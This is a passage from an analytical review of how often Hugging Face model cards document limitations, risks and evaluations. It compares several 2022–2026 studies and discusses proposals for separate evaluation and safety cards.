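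The median card in the 2025 collection had 238 words. The mean was 436 because a few files were very long, including one of about 2.8 million words. The 2022 cards averaged 191 words, but that count excluded tables and code, so comparing the two means doesn't show how much cards have grown. Laufer and colleagues also found that cards tend to get shorter and more standardised as developers adapt one model into another.

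Cards were already common among models that people use. Schölzel found that just under 90% of repositories with at least three likes had a card throughout the period from December 2020 to September 2023. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) in January 2026. The growth since 2022 therefore probably came mostly from models with few users.

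### Limitations and risks

Lang Oreamuno and colleagues also manually sorted the sections of 378 randomly chosen cards, using the headings of the 2018 proposal. They found "Training Data" in 57.7% of cards and "Intended Use" in 52.4%, but "Ethical Considerations" and "Caveats and Recommendations" in only one card each (0.3%).

The 0.3% is consistent with the 17.4% that Liang and colleagues found for Limitations. Hugging Face's older template put limitations in a section called "Intended uses & limitations", and people sorting by the 2018 headings would probably have filed that section under Intended Use. A keyword search for limitations could have counted it under Limitations.

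In 31% of the hand-sorted cards, the Intended Use section had no content. Trainer's placeholders may account for many of these, which makes it even less likely that the 17.4% includes empty headings.

The largest recent measurement appears to nearly match the 2022 count. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, studied 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of a model's components and documentation. They generated one for each model with software from OWASP, a software security organisation, and checked which fields the software had filled. It had filled the technical limitations field for 16.7% of models and the safety risk assessment field for 9.8%.

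The similarity between 16.7% and 17.4% is partly a coincidence. The new figure is a share of models, including any without a card, and it leaves out the least downloaded models, which tend to have the least documentation. The software also misses a lot. It found no intended use, ethical considerations or evaluation metric for any of the 97,940 models, although people reading cards often find intended uses. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the extraction method may affect which fields appear. If the software overlooks some limitations too, the true share is higher than 16.7%.

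Comparisons within their sample are more informative, because the same software processed every model. The software found technical limitations for 49.0% of models with both a linked paper and a named dataset, but for only 7.2% of models with neither. Among models with both, the share was 83.6% for the 2,216 without a licence and 37.0% for those with one. It seems unlikely that developers who omit the licence take more care over limitations, but a batch of cards copied from one template could explain the difference.

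Smaller samples give much higher figures. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, rated the coverage of 11 topics in 100 Hugging Face cards as detailed, mentioned only or absent. About 65% of the cards addressed safety evaluation and about 60% addressed bias, though often only superficially. They reported, without an exact figure in the text, that cards frequently mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth. They did not explain how they chose the cards, but more than 90% had information on computing requirements, which suggests that the sample leaned towards well-documented models.

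Wu and colleagues read 18 cards drawn from the most downloaded and most liked models, and a keyword check found text on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. A card that described only the model's intended use would have counted. The sampled cards were also long, with a median of about 1,040 words, more than twice the median for popular models. Even without these problems, the sample is so small that 12 out of 18 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 40% to 87%.

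Chae and colleagues used the least demanding criterion. They searched for safety-related terms based on a US government risk framework, and 376 of their 500 models had at least one. Terms about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks matched 256 models. It's unlikely that half of all popular models have cards that discuss these risks, so some matches may have come from passing references, such as the name of a chemistry test.

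| Source | Sample | What counted | Result | Comparison with 17.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | 378 random cards, July 2022 | Ethical Considerations; Caveats and Recommendations | 0.3% each | Similar cards, different categories |
| Schölzel | Repositories with at least three likes, to September 2023 | A heading with a word such as "risk" or "limitation" | 15–20% of cards | Similar measure, better-liked models |
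| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads, 2026 | Technical limitations found by software | 16.7% of models | Rough, and probably too low |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards, selection unexplained, 2025 | Any mention of safety evaluation | About 65% | Unfair |
| Wu and colleagues | 18 popular cards, 2026 | Intended use, limitations, risks or misuse | 12 of 18 | Unfair |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded open-weight models, 2026 | Any safety-related term | 75.2% of models | Unfair |

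The samples of popular models are closer to the top-100 cards in the 2022 snapshot, 39% of which had a Limitations section, but the studies of those samples still used much broader tests. None of these studies repeated the 2022 keyword search on a later snapshot, so the change since then is uncertain, though it is fairly clear that the gap has not closed. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), which used cards from July 2024, also reports that most cards do not mention risks, but gives no percentage there.

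### Popularity and documentation

Bhat and colleagues seem to contradict the finding that popular models have fuller cards. They rated 132 documents on 22 yes-or-no questions taken from the 2018 proposal, such as whether the document explains when not to use the model. Fifty were Hugging Face cards, 20 from the 100 most downloaded models and 30 from the next 270. They found no significant difference between these two groups.

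But all 370 models had more than 5,000 downloads a month, so even the "less popular" ones were in roughly the top 1% of the Hub. Liang and colleagues compared the top 100 with everything else, including thousands of models that hardly anyone had downloaded.

The samples were also too small to reveal a moderate difference. In the 2022 snapshot, 39% of the top 100 cards and about 20% of the next 900 had a Limitations section. If Bhat and colleagues had found about the same gap, with 8 of 20 cards in one group and 6 of 30 in the other, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

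Other comparisons fit this explanation. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found moderate differences between the more downloaded and less downloaded halves of their cards in several sections, including Intended Use and Evaluation Data. Wu and colleagues cite research by Jones and colleagues in which the 1,000 most downloaded models scored higher for documentation than the 1,000 least downloaded. Chae and colleagues, who looked only at the top 500, found almost no relationship between downloads and the number of safety-related terms. The number varied more by developer in that group, and models from Meta and Google had more of these terms than Alibaba's Qwen models.

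Schölzel compared each repository with itself over time and found that a risk section was associated with about 20 more likes. He warned against concluding that the section caused the likes, because a developer whose model attracts users has more reason to document it.

### Hugging Face cards and ordinary READMEs

Bhat and colleagues also compared the Hugging Face cards with three other sets of documents:

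- 24 model cards from GitHub, a site for sharing code
- 28 model cards published by companies
- 30 GitHub READMEs for models that never mention model cards

The company cards scored highest on 11 of the 22 questions and the GitHub model cards on eight. The Hugging Face cards were, on average, about as informative as the ordinary READMEs. Only one of the 50 discussed ethics or bias.

Bhat and colleagues concluded that calling a README a model card does not make developers follow the proposal. The comparison supports that, since Hugging Face developers get the label automatically. It is weaker evidence that the format itself improves documentation, because GitHub developers who wrote a model card chose to, and they might have written careful documentation under any name. Companies also have staff and legal reasons to document their products.

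Bhat and colleagues took the ordinary READMEs from three kinds of project (object detection, sentiment analysis and face generation) and picked only repositories that had a README. On the Hub, they chose only popular models. Neither group was a random sample, so a typical Hugging Face card might do better or worse than a typical README.

The raters recorded only whether information was present, but they noticed large differences in quality. For example, they counted two cards as stating what inputs the model is for. One, on Hugging Face, described its model as a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model", which leaves a reader to guess whether it suits news articles, reviews or transcribed speech. The other, Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, which detects people, bags and faces in pictures, listed problems with objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, objects more than 20% hidden, and dark scenes.

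### Rising or falling

Liang and colleagues found that Limitations sections were becoming less common, while Schölzel found that risk sections were becoming more common. He counted a card as having a risk section if any heading contained "risk", "bias", "limitation", "safety" or "ethic". The share of such cards grew from 10% to between 15% and 20% over about three years.

The two samples differ in ways that could produce opposite trends. Schölzel's requirement of three likes excludes most models that people trained as exercises and uploaded with automatic cards. If such uploads drove the decline across the whole Hub, his sample would largely miss it. His data also run a year past the October 2022 snapshot, so they include the period after Hugging Face released its guidebook and new template.

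His measure could also exaggerate the improvement. It counts a heading even if the text below is a placeholder, and both Trainer's template and Hugging Face's new one include a heading that qualifies. Some of the increase may therefore come from developers who imported a template and never filled it in.

### Would a complete card be enough?

Some researchers argue that even a complete card would leave out much of what users of current models need. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 68 papers about reporting test results and identified two gaps in the 2018 format. The format has no dedicated place for safety tests, and it does not tell developers to state the benchmark, metric and prompting method for each ability they test, even though a language model's score can change considerably with the prompt.

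Their proposed EvalCard is a short set of tables for this information, linked from the model card. In their example for OLMo 2, an open language model, the score of 85.1 on a set of school mathematics problems comes with a note that the prompt contained eight worked examples. The format also makes missing tests easy to see, as in the example for a small Qwen model, which lists 63 languages and ten or so benchmark scores but has only "N.A." under safety evaluations and outside risk assessments.

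*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a separate project with a similar name, automatically collected public test results and combined them with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. It covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold about half the time. A developer could therefore fill in the Evaluation section and still give readers a number they cannot check or compare.

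Chae and colleagues focus on people who adapt open models. Developers often train a model partly on another model's output, and the next developer may have no way to tell where its refusals of certain requests came from. Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" that records a model's ancestry, the sources of its safety training and its behaviour in realistic attempts at misuse. They also want models to have use policies, which only 21.2% of the 500 they examined had, and licences that make those policies enforceable.

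Some of the missing information already has a place in the original format. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared ten model cards with 43 requirements drawn mainly from ethics guidelines. All ten cards explained something about the quality of the training or testing. None explained which factors affect the model's accuracy, although the 2018 proposal has a section for this. Half of the cards came from a list that earlier researchers had singled out as good.

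Some practical arguments also favor short, flexible cards. Puhlfürß and colleagues point out that developers accept simple frameworks more readily, though these may leave out important detail. Chae and colleagues discuss the objection that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform people and crowd out more useful information. They reply that developers can handle more technical detail than ordinary consumers, but still advise against overloading the template.

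A form designed for the most capable models would also be a poor fit for many models on the Hub. Mamirov and colleagues warn against adding another documentation standard to the many that exist, and propose a core set of 20 to 30 fields instead. But their own scorecard has 36 items and gives 45% of the marks to critical risks and safety evaluation. These include help with biological weapons and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). The smile detector from the 2018 paper would lose most of those marks for lacking tests that don't apply to it.

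Hugging Face's dataset cards use a longer standard template. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues examined 321 of them and found every main section present, because Hugging Face enforced the template. But only 17% of the sections on how the dataset was created had any content, and only 9% of those on considerations for using it. If model cards had a compulsory limitations heading, most of those sections could easily be empty too.

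For this reason, a separate evaluation record looks more promising than a longer model card. The developer of a small classifier could ignore it, while a company releasing a general-purpose model could use it to report safety results. Ghosh and colleagues designed their record to be useful even when incomplete. They don't ask developers to fill in another form, because few developers filled in earlier ones. Their system can only collect results that someone has already published.
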